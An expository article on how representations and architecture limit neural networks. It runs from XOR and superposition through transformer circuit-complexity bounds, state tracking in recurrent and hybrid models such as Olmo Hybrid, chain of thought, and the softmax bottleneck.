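# Whether learned representations constrain what neural systems can model or report

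## What does it mean for a representation to limit what a network can model or report?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. The network computes other numbers between its input and its output, and the input affects the output only through them. Some patterns in these intermediate numbers carry information, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or what language a sentence is in. Such a pattern is a representation if later steps of the computation can use it. A representation may be about the outside world or the network's own processing.

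Representations can limit a network at four stages. Content is *expressible* if some setting of the network's parameters would encode it, and *learned* if training reached such a setting. It is *used* if the network's behaviour depends on it, and *reportable* if the network can state it. Much of the argument about what neural networks cannot do comes from confusing these stages. A function of two bits is enough to show how they differ.

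### The XOR example

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between the network's input and output is called a hidden layer. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

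XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single linear unit cannot compute it. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) then require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both sums, so more training data would not help.

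Adding one hidden layer lets a network compute XOR. *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter from a University of Notre Dame course, builds XOR as OR minus AND. Two hidden units are enough: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the output h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

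The unit h₂ computes AND: it is active only when both bits are 1. When the cases are plotted by their hidden activations instead of their original bits, a straight line separates those that should give 1 from the others. In 1969, people could set the weights for XOR by hand, but, as the textbook chapter *Breaking Through* points out, nobody then had a generally effective way to train a network with hidden layers.

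Even with a good training method, what a network learns depends on the examples. If the training set omits (1,1), the three remaining cases fit both XOR and OR. Suppose the two hidden units stay as they are and only the output, a·h₁ + c·h₂, is trained. In all three cases h₂ is zero, so the examples push a to 1 but have no effect on c. The network computes XOR if c = −2 and OR if c = −1, so its output for (1,1) depends on c's initial value and on any preference built into the training method. One common preference is a small penalty on large weights, which moves c towards 0 and brings the output for (1,1) close to 2. If outputs above a half are rounded to 1, the network then computes OR.

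Such a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data is called an inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, connect it with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm outperforms any other on average across all the functions that might have produced the data. An algorithm extrapolates well on a family of functions because it favours that family. Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the function being learned. The penalty on large weights helps if that function is OR and hurts if it is XOR.

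The network with c = 0 also shows that a network can represent a property without using it to produce its output. Its unit h₂ still detects AND without error, so a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations) would find AND every time. But the output does not depend on h₂, so switching the unit on or off by hand would not change the network's behaviour.

When c is set back to −2, the output does depend on h₂. The network outputs 0 for both (0,0), where h₂ is off, and (1,1), where h₂ is on, so an output of 0 alone does not reveal whether h₂ is on. The network also cannot report the state of h₂ separately, because its only output values are 0 and 1, and the XOR task uses both. Adding another output connected to h₂ would remove this restriction.

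The best-known theorems about the power of neural networks concern only expressibility. Universal approximation theorems establish that a network with one hidden layer, enough hidden units and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. They do not specify how many hidden units are needed, as *Feedforward Neural Networks* notes, and that number can matter a great deal. The chapter's general method for functions of bits uses one term for every input that should give 1. For parity, which extends XOR to many bits and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, this takes 524,288 terms at 20 bits. Smaller networks for parity exist, but the theorems do not guarantee that a network of fixed size can approximate an arbitrary function. They also do not address whether training would find the weights or whether the network could report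 what its hidden units hold.

### Transformers and the residual stream

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory for all the layers. The vector initially encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. Each layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. The feedforward layers between them are much wider versions of the XOR network, and they process each position separately.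 At the end, a fixed table of weights called the unembedding converts the vector into scores over the vocabulary.

So anything an early layer computes and a later layer uses must pass through these vectors. They also carry much information that isn't needed to predict the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts about him before the text requires them. If the sentence later calls for his sport, a later position retrieves "basketball". The other facts may never affect the output, much like h₂ in the network with c = 0.

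A single vector can represent several features, or properties that the network tracks, such as basketball and Chicago. The usual explanation, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Directions still work well as an approximation for many other features.

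### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. If features needed right angles, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything a language model has to keep track of. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The overlap between two directions can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. For two random directions, this cosine is a sum of d small products, some positive and some negative, that mostly cancel. The result is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also gives the 1/√d scaling for randomly chosen feature directions.

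Larger overlaps quickly become rare. The chance that two random directions in d dimensions overlap by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, one can draw about 28,000 random directions before expecting even one pair to overlap by more than 0.1. With four times as many dimensions, the number is about 6 × 10¹⁷. For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

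Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it represented more of them when each was rarely active. In some such models, the feature directions form a regular pentagon.

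In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, and directions two steps apart overlap by −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. If two neighbours are active at that strength, each reads 1.31, and if two features two steps apart are active, each reads only 0.19. This cross-talk is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the total squared overlap of n unit-length directions in d dimensions. The pentagon already meets this bound, so rearranging its directions cannot reduce the total. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings when a single feature is active, but it also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

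A layer can store more features than it has dimensions only because few of them are active together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how the required width depends on the number active at once. Suppose the network has m features, at most k are active on any input, and a fixed weighted sum must read each feature accurately. Then a width of order k² log m is enough, and nearly that much is necessary. Because the width grows only with the logarithm of m, a layer can store exponentially many features, but doubling k roughly quadruples the necessary width. With a nonlinear decoder, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. A layer can therefore store a feature as a direction without a weighted sum being able to read it accurately, though people often treat storing and reading as the same thing.

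Learned representations can also make a network harder to interpret or edit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that individual neurons come to respond to several features, so a change aimed at one feature may alter others.

In a minimal example of superposition, Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only f₁ is on, h is 1; if only f₂ is on, h is −1. In both cases, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for 99% of the variance of each feature, while no linear decoder accounts for more than half. But when both features are on, h is 0, exactly as when neither is. No later layer, however large, can therefore compute AND or OR from h, though it can still compute XOR, which is the absolute value of h. The representation prevents the rest of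 the network from modeling some functions of the features but not others.

### One wrong answer, several causes

Suppose a network is meant to compute XOR but outputs 1 for (1,1). It may be a single linear unit, which cannot compute XOR without another layer. It may have a hidden layer but have been trained only on the other three examples, which fit both OR and XOR, so it never formed an AND unit and needs the missing example. Or it may contain a perfect AND unit whose output weight is zero, and need only that weight changed. All three networks give the same wrong output, so that output alone doesn't show that the architecture cannot compute XOR.

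Examining a network's activations helps, but probe scores are easy to misread. A linear probe would score poorly on the code h = f₁ − f₂, even though both features can nearly always be recovered from it, so a low score does not show that a feature is absent. Many different properties may be readable from the same activations, and, as Vafa and colleagues point out, standard probes do not reveal which of them the model relies on, so a high score is not evidence of use. Evidence of use comes from causal interventions, in which an experimenter changes an activation during a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

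A model may represent something and act on it without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that language models can report only a small part of what they represent. A correct report also may not come from the model inspecting its own state. Anyone who sees the two input bits can work out the state of h₂ without looking inside the network, so a correct answer about h₂ does not by itself show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its state that an observer of its text lacks.

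That last difficulty arises because representations can be about different things. The unit h₂ represents a fact about the input, that both bits are 1. A representation of the fact that *h₂ is active* would be second-order, meaning that it represents another of the network's own representations. A network may have many representations of its input but no second-order ones. Training on XOR, for instance, rewards correct outputs but not keeping track of hidden units.

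When the network runs normally, the two facts are either both true or both false, so no list of inputs and answers could show which one a report was tracking. An experimenter can make them differ only by forcing h₂ on while the input is (0,0). An extra output wired to h₂ would then switch on, correctly reporting the unit's state but misreporting the bits.

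## Are there problems that an architecture cannot solve whatever its weights?

No choice of weights lets a single linear unit compute XOR. The question is harder to pose for transformers, because they accept inputs of different lengths. At any one length, a large enough network could solve any problem by storing the correct output for every possible input. But a real transformer has a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, and users want it to work on long inputs as well as short ones. For some quite simple problems, such as tracking a ball under shuffled cups, no transformer that answers immediately can be right at every length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

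### Constant-depth circuits

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even with unlimited hardware. Each circuit takes a fixed number of bits, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

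TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. This means that as the input length n grows, the depth stays bounded and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A gate may have any number of inputs. A majority gate, which is a simple kind of linear threshold unit, outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs lets it check whether at least k of the original inputs are 1.

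A few layers of such gates can count the 1s in an input. To compute parity, a circuit checks for each odd k whether at least k bits but fewer than k + 1 are 1, and an OR gate combines the results. For 20 bits, this takes only 41 gates.

In the class NC¹, gates have at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, because two-input gates can also count n bits in logarithmic depth. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but this conjecture, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, has not been proved.

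### From a transformer to a circuit

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that threshold circuits can simulate transformers. These proofs usually assume that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a precision of order log n bits, which is enough to write down a position in an input of length n. The simplest version also assumes that the vectors have a fixed length.

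Most of a transformer's operations involve only a few numbers at a time. Together these numbers have at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c, and so at most n^c possible values. A circuit can compute any function of them by looking up the answer in a table, with one AND gate to match each row and OR gates to produce the output bits. This circuit has polynomial size and constant depth. Circuits of this kind can compute the initial vectors, the feedforward layers and most of attention.

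An attention layer computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j to get a score s_ij, then averages the values v_j with weights that depend on the scores:

y_i = Σ_j exp(s_ij) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_ij)

Each score and each exponential again depends on only a few numbers, so a table can compute it. The two sums run over as many as n positions, so a table for either would be exponentially large. Threshold gates can instead add n numbers of this precision in constant depth, and one more table does the division.

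If simulating one layer takes depth D, simulating L layers takes depth L × D. With 32 layers and a depth of 20 for each, the total depth would be 640, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million. The transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰. This argument holds for any weights and does not rely on an unproved conjecture.

More precision does not seem to remove the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. With only a constant number of bits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a transformer cannot attend evenly over ever longer inputs, and it falls into AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. If the length of the vectors may grow polynomially with n, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve everything in TC⁰, so the limit is close to exact.

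### Five cups and a ball

State tracking means keeping up with a system's state through a sequence of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shell game with five cups, where every move swaps two of them. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 takes it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to locate the ball.

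A circuit of logarithmic depth can solve the problem. It replaces each pair of neighbouring moves with a single equivalent rearrangement, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and repeats until one remains. For 1,024 moves this takes ten rounds. The problem is therefore in NC¹.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that it is also as hard as any problem in NC¹, or "NC¹-complete". His method turns a logical formula into a sequence of shuffles. One shuffle, *a*, moves the cup at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Another, *b*, moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The sequence for the AND of two bits x and y is *a*, *b*, the reverse of *a* and the reverse of *b*, leaving out *a* and its reverse if x is 0, and *b* and its reverse if y is 0. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel and a ball at position 1 ends where it started. If both bits are 1, the ball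 moves to 2, 1, 5 and finally 3.

The combined shuffle moves all five cups round a single cycle, like *a* and *b*, so it can be used to build larger formulas. NOT needs only one more fixed shuffle. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of moves by four, so a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. With three or four cups the construction fails, because repeated nesting eventually produces shuffles that do nothing. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) connects this difference to unsolvability, a property that the group of permutations of n objects has whenever n is at least five.

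Suppose a fixed-depth transformer could follow five cups through any number of shuffles. A TC⁰ circuit could simulate it. Since constant-depth circuits can also translate any NC¹ problem into shuffles, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer exists.

*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* describes an NC¹-complete problem for a machine with five states and two input symbols. One symbol moves the machine one step around a cycle of all five states, and the other moves it one step around a cycle of four and leaves the fifth unchanged. The problem is difficult for a transformer because it must combine any number of these changes in a fixed number of layers. Applying one change per layer would require more layers for longer inputs. Memory is not the obstacle, since storing the current state takes less than three bits.

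The same structure appears in ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a Python program that repeatedly reassigns five variables and then checks the value of one. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) includes the phrase "the child of the enemy of Ann", which also resembles a chain of permutations, each moving from one person to another.

### Has anyone settled the conjecture?

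Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ still appears to be an open question in early December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have ruled that out. Reports 280 to 327 in ECCC (2026), an online archive of complexity research, include no proof either way. The latest is dated 21 November.

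A proof that five cups are too hard for TC⁰ would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size at every constant depth. Known bounds are far weaker. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, shows that some problems require nearly n³ connections, but only for threshold circuits of depth two. Nag also cites an older bound for parity at depth d of n^(1 + c^(−d)) connections, where c is a constant above 1. This bound falls towards n as the depth increases. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a bound of the same form for an NC¹-complete problem would prove the conjecture if it held for every c above 1.

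AI systems have been settling related questions quickly. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. An OpenAI paper released around the same time contains a new lower bound for unrestricted Boolean circuits, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The bound is for finding duplicates in a list and grows only slightly faster than the list's length. Neither result separates TC⁰ from NC¹.

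### Recurrent layers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state as it goes, which seems ideal for following cups. Traditional recurrent networks have a nonlinear update and can express the task, but they are slow to train because each step must wait for the one before. State space models use a linear update instead:

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

Here x_t is the current input and h_t is the state after that input. Linear updates can be combined in pairs, like shuffles, so training can process many positions in parallel. In many of these models, including the widely used Mamba, the matrix A is also diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and does not mix with the others.

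Diagonal matrices limit state tracking because their product is the same in either order, so any record of the order has to come from the term b(x_t). In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove that even with b, one diagonal layer with finite precision can track a group of reversible moves only if the moves commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

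Two layers are enough to track three cups. The first tracks whether the arrangement is currently flipped, and the second tracks its rotation, with the first determining the direction of each turn. In general, k layers are enough exactly when the group breaks down into k commutative stages. The group for five cups has no such breakdown, so no number of diagonal layers can track them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) had already placed models such as Mamba in TC⁰, but that result rules out five cups only if we assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The proof by Shakerinava and colleagues does not need this assumption.

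Other linear layers avoid the problem by letting the numbers in the state mix. Olmo Hybrid, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a version of a layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix S, which it updates as follows:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

The layer computes k_t, v_t, α_t and β_t from the current token. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade, and the last term stores the vector v_t along the unit vector k_t. The bracket leaves the part of the existing state at right angles to k_t unchanged and multiplies the part along k_t by 1 − 2β_t, an eigenvalue of the bracket that is negative when β_t is above a half.

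The sign matters because swapping two entries of the state, like swapping two cups, requires a negative multiplier. When k_t = (1, −1)/√2 and β_t approaches 1, the bracket approaches the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which makes this swap. The original Gated DeltaNet lacked the factor of 2, so its multiplier cannot go below 0. For the same k_t and β_t, its bracket approaches a matrix in which every entry is ½, which replaces both entries with their average and erases the record of which cup held the ball.

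Merrill and colleagues tested this by training small models on short programs. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of variable updates grew, while the recurrent model's stayed nearly perfect. A recurrent model without negative eigenvalues scored only 22% after 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

Recurrent layers have a different limit, which can be proved without relying on a conjecture. If a network reads a list of m arbitrary bits but its state can store fewer than m, at least two different lists must produce the same state. The network will then give the same answer for both lists when asked about a position where they differ, so one answer will be wrong. In the experiments, the recurrent model's accuracy at retrieving one bit fell to 68% for lists of 128 bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer's accuracy stayed near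 100% because attention can access every earlier position.

A hybrid model, which mixes both kinds of layer, can track state and look things up. Merrill and colleagues prove that it can also solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone (again assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ for the transformer). The problem is to shuffle five pointers and then read the list entry that one of them points to. The trained hybrid solved it almost perfectly. *M²RNN* (2026) instead addresses the same limits by returning to a nonlinear update with a matrix as its state.

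### Chain of thought

A transformer can also gain serial steps without changing its layers. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text and reads it back before answering. In the cup problem, it can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each step then requires only the last position and the next swap, however long the sequence is.

How much this helps depends on how long the text may be. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the following results, which assume precision of order log n unless otherwise stated. Some also assume an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

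| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or of order log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Of order n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. To simulate one, the transformer writes a token for every step, recording the machine's state, the symbol written and the head's movement. Adding up the movements gives the head's current position. Attention then finds the last time the head was there, and the token from that step contains the symbol now at that position. The result that matters most for the cups, also stated in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), is that a transformer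 can simulate any finite-state machine with intermediate text whose length grows linearly with the input.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

An architecture that tracks state better does not necessarily make a better language model. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, so three recurrent layers precede each layer of full attention. The models have 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters, and each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. They are closely but not perfectly matched. For example, the hybrid has fewer heads per layer, and its later training used a larger batch size and slightly different data.

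The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It matched the transformer's prediction error on ordinary web text with 35% fewer. On RULER, a test of using information from long texts, it did slightly worse at 4,000 tokens and better at every longer length:

| Model and method of extending its context | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
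|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens combines the effect of the new architecture with that of DroPE, a different way of handling positions. With YaRN in both models, the gain is 6 points. It is also not clear that the gain comes from state tracking, since RULER depends heavily on recall, where attention has the theoretical advantage. A simpler explanation may be that the recurrent layers carry information further than the 4,096-token reach of the layers they replaced.

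After the main phase of training, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). The code result is awkward for the theory, whose main practical example is tracking variables. A further phase of training on selected data put the hybrid ahead in both areas, but it fell behind on hard mathematics when both models learned to reason at length. It scored 66.2 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 69.6 for Olmo 3. After a stage of training to answer without long reasoning, and then a final round of training from preferences, the hybrid scored 10.1 and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. Merrill and colleagues suspect that a training recipe designed for the transformer suits the hybrid less well, and they also had trouble with numerical precision in its recurrent layers.

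Smaller experiments gave a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, on identical data, and fitted their prediction error with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. A lower B means that a model needs less data to reach the same error. Extrapolating from the fits, the researchers estimate that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

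Why should the ability to track permutations help with ordinary text? Merrill and colleagues build on a theory in which predicting text consists of many separate small tasks, some much more common than others. If an architecture can express a task, a small part of the network can handle every case, and it learns to do so from a modest number of examples, T. If not, the network can still memorise the common cases, but this takes a larger number, T′. Suppose that a fraction ε of the tasks is inexpressible and that the network eventually does equally well on both kinds. Then B is proportional to

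(1 − ε) T^β + ε T′^β

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and so a smaller B. Memorising may also take up more parameters, so a smaller ε could leave more room for tasks that both architectures can express. As a rough illustration, if the transformer could not express a tenth of the tasks and the hybrid could express them all, T′ would have to be nearly 50 times T to account for the fitted values of B. The researchers caution against taking the theory's exact numbers seriously.

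The paper's own experiments give a stronger reason to doubt that better state tracking caused the savings. Removing negative eigenvalues badly damaged state tracking in the small models, so it should also have reduced the savings if state tracking were the cause. But at about a billion parameters, a hybrid without negative eigenvalues had an average prediction error of 0.667 bits per byte, essentially the same as the chosen design's 0.669, while the transformer's was 0.682. However, a hybrid built with Mamba layers, which stay within TC⁰, did worse than the transformer at this size, as the theory predicts. The layers without negative eigenvalues might also have some other advantage in expressivity that nobody has identified. The gain in efficiency is well supported, but the explanation for it is still mostly a hypothesis.

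### How far the theorems reach

The TC⁰ limit is asymptotic. It rules out a single transformer that works at every length, but it implies little about any particular length. Combining moves in pairs takes only ten rounds for 1,024 moves and twenty for about a million, so a transformer with a few dozen layers might have enough depth for quite long sequences if it learned this method. Real models also have a maximum input length, so in practice the limit concerns how much depth or size a task requires.

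The limit is also about the worst case. A network that fails on a single input has not solved the problem, though it might still be right nearly all the time. But for permutations, hard cases are not rare. One can disguise any sequence by inserting a random shuffle after each move and undoing it before the next, which makes the individual moves look random but leaves the final arrangement unchanged. If a transformer were right on most random sequences, a constant-depth circuit could get every sequence right by running the transformer on many disguised copies of it and taking the most common answer.

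A model may also fail to learn a problem that its architecture can solve. Two layers of a diagonal model called AUSSM can track the permutations of three objects, and Shakerinava and colleagues wrote down suitable weights. But when they trained several recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 moves and tested them on up to 1,000, none of the two-layer diagonal models kept 90% accuracy at 100 moves or more. A single-layer nonlinear network kept that accuracy at 1,000 moves.

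When the researchers instead started the AUSSM close to the known solution, it learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. So good weights existed, but training from a random start did not find them. The nonlinear network can express the 60 even permutations of five objects, but it also failed to learn to track them over long sequences. What an architecture allows is a separate question from what training finds, which may be a shortcut that fails on longer inputs.

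### The refuted time hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed about 25 years earlier. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the new algorithm takes time of roughly exp(n/√log n), which is less than exponential. The result also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about conditions with more terms.

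Several results about attention assumed the strong version of the hypothesis. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the input length. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde in 2022, and Alman and Song in 2023, used the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm can do substantially better in certain settings, even if it only approximates the result. Alman and Yu later used it to argue that architectures with faster substitutes for attention must fail at some tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. These arguments no longer establish their conclusions. The conclusions may still be true, since a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not itself provide one for attention, and some may follow from weaker assumptions.

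The refutation of these hypotheses does not affect the TC⁰ results, which concern the number of steps that must happen in sequence, not the total running time. The simulation of a transformer by a circuit assumes no hypothesis. The result for five cups does assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but that conjecture does not follow from the refuted hypotheses, and their refutation does not disprove it. Still, it is unproved, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was. Hundreds of studies had relied on that hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long doubted it in public.

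### Models that reason at length

The TC⁰ limit applies to a transformer that answers at once or after very little intermediate text. Such a transformer cannot reliably follow five cups, even though models built largely on this architecture have proved VP ≠ VNP. Models that solve hard problems write at length first, and with a chain of thought of polynomial length, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P. Many also run programs, which add more serial steps.

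Complexity theory also does not measure how hard it is to prove one particular theorem. It classifies problems with infinitely many instances by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with instance size, and a single theorem is only one instance. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect failure at famous open problems, so success at them is not evidence against it.

The theorems imply that, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer cannot always skip the intermediate steps. Even if it can follow any number of swaps by writing down each position, it cannot give the right answer immediately for sequences of every length. The steps also have to pass through the text, because information within a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token that the model has written. The limits of the output layer therefore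 restrict what a model can carry from one step of its reasoning to the next, as well as what it can tell a reader.

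## Do the input encoding and the output layer limit what a model can take in or say?

Everything a language model writes passes through the unembedding, which turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into scores for perhaps a hundred thousand tokens. As a result, the model can't produce some combinations of scores, though this barely restricts which token can get the top score. Losing information at the input can be worse, because if an image encoder gives two different pictures the same vector, no later layer can distinguish them.

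### The softmax bottleneck

Let h be the final vector at some position, which depends on the text so far (the context), and let w_x be the unembedding's vector for token x. Both have d entries. The score of x, called its logit, is the dot product h·w_x, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(x | context) = exp(h·w_x) / Σ_y exp(h·w_y)

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, asked which sets of probabilities this formula can produce. A table of logits with a row for each of N contexts and a column for each of V tokens is the product of an N × d matrix and a d × V matrix. Its rank is therefore at most d, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Converting the logits to log-probabilities subtracts the logarithm of the denominator, which is the same for every token in a row, so the rank rises to at most d + 1. If the true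 table of log-probabilities for a language has a higher rank, no network with this output layer can match it exactly.

If the hidden state h is a single number (d = 1) and three tokens have output vectors −1, 0 and 1, their logits are −h, 0 and h. The middle token's probability is always the geometric mean of the other two, so if the outer tokens are equally likely, all three must have probability one third.

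*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) points to a more realistic case. The vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, with king − man equal to queen − woman. If this holds exactly, the formula forces P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man) in every context. Suppose a sentence has mentioned a king and a woman, and the next word is equally likely to be either. The model should give each word a probability of a half, but it can't give both more than a quarter while keeping them equal. Real parallelograms are only approximate, so the model can exceed a quarter for each, though this may require a very long h.

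The true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can check the rank of the true table. Yang and colleagues argued that the rank is high because the next word depends heavily on context. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in world news but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They also built an output layer that avoids this limit. It computes several context vectors, applies a softmax to each and averages the resulting probabilities. On a small standard test, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

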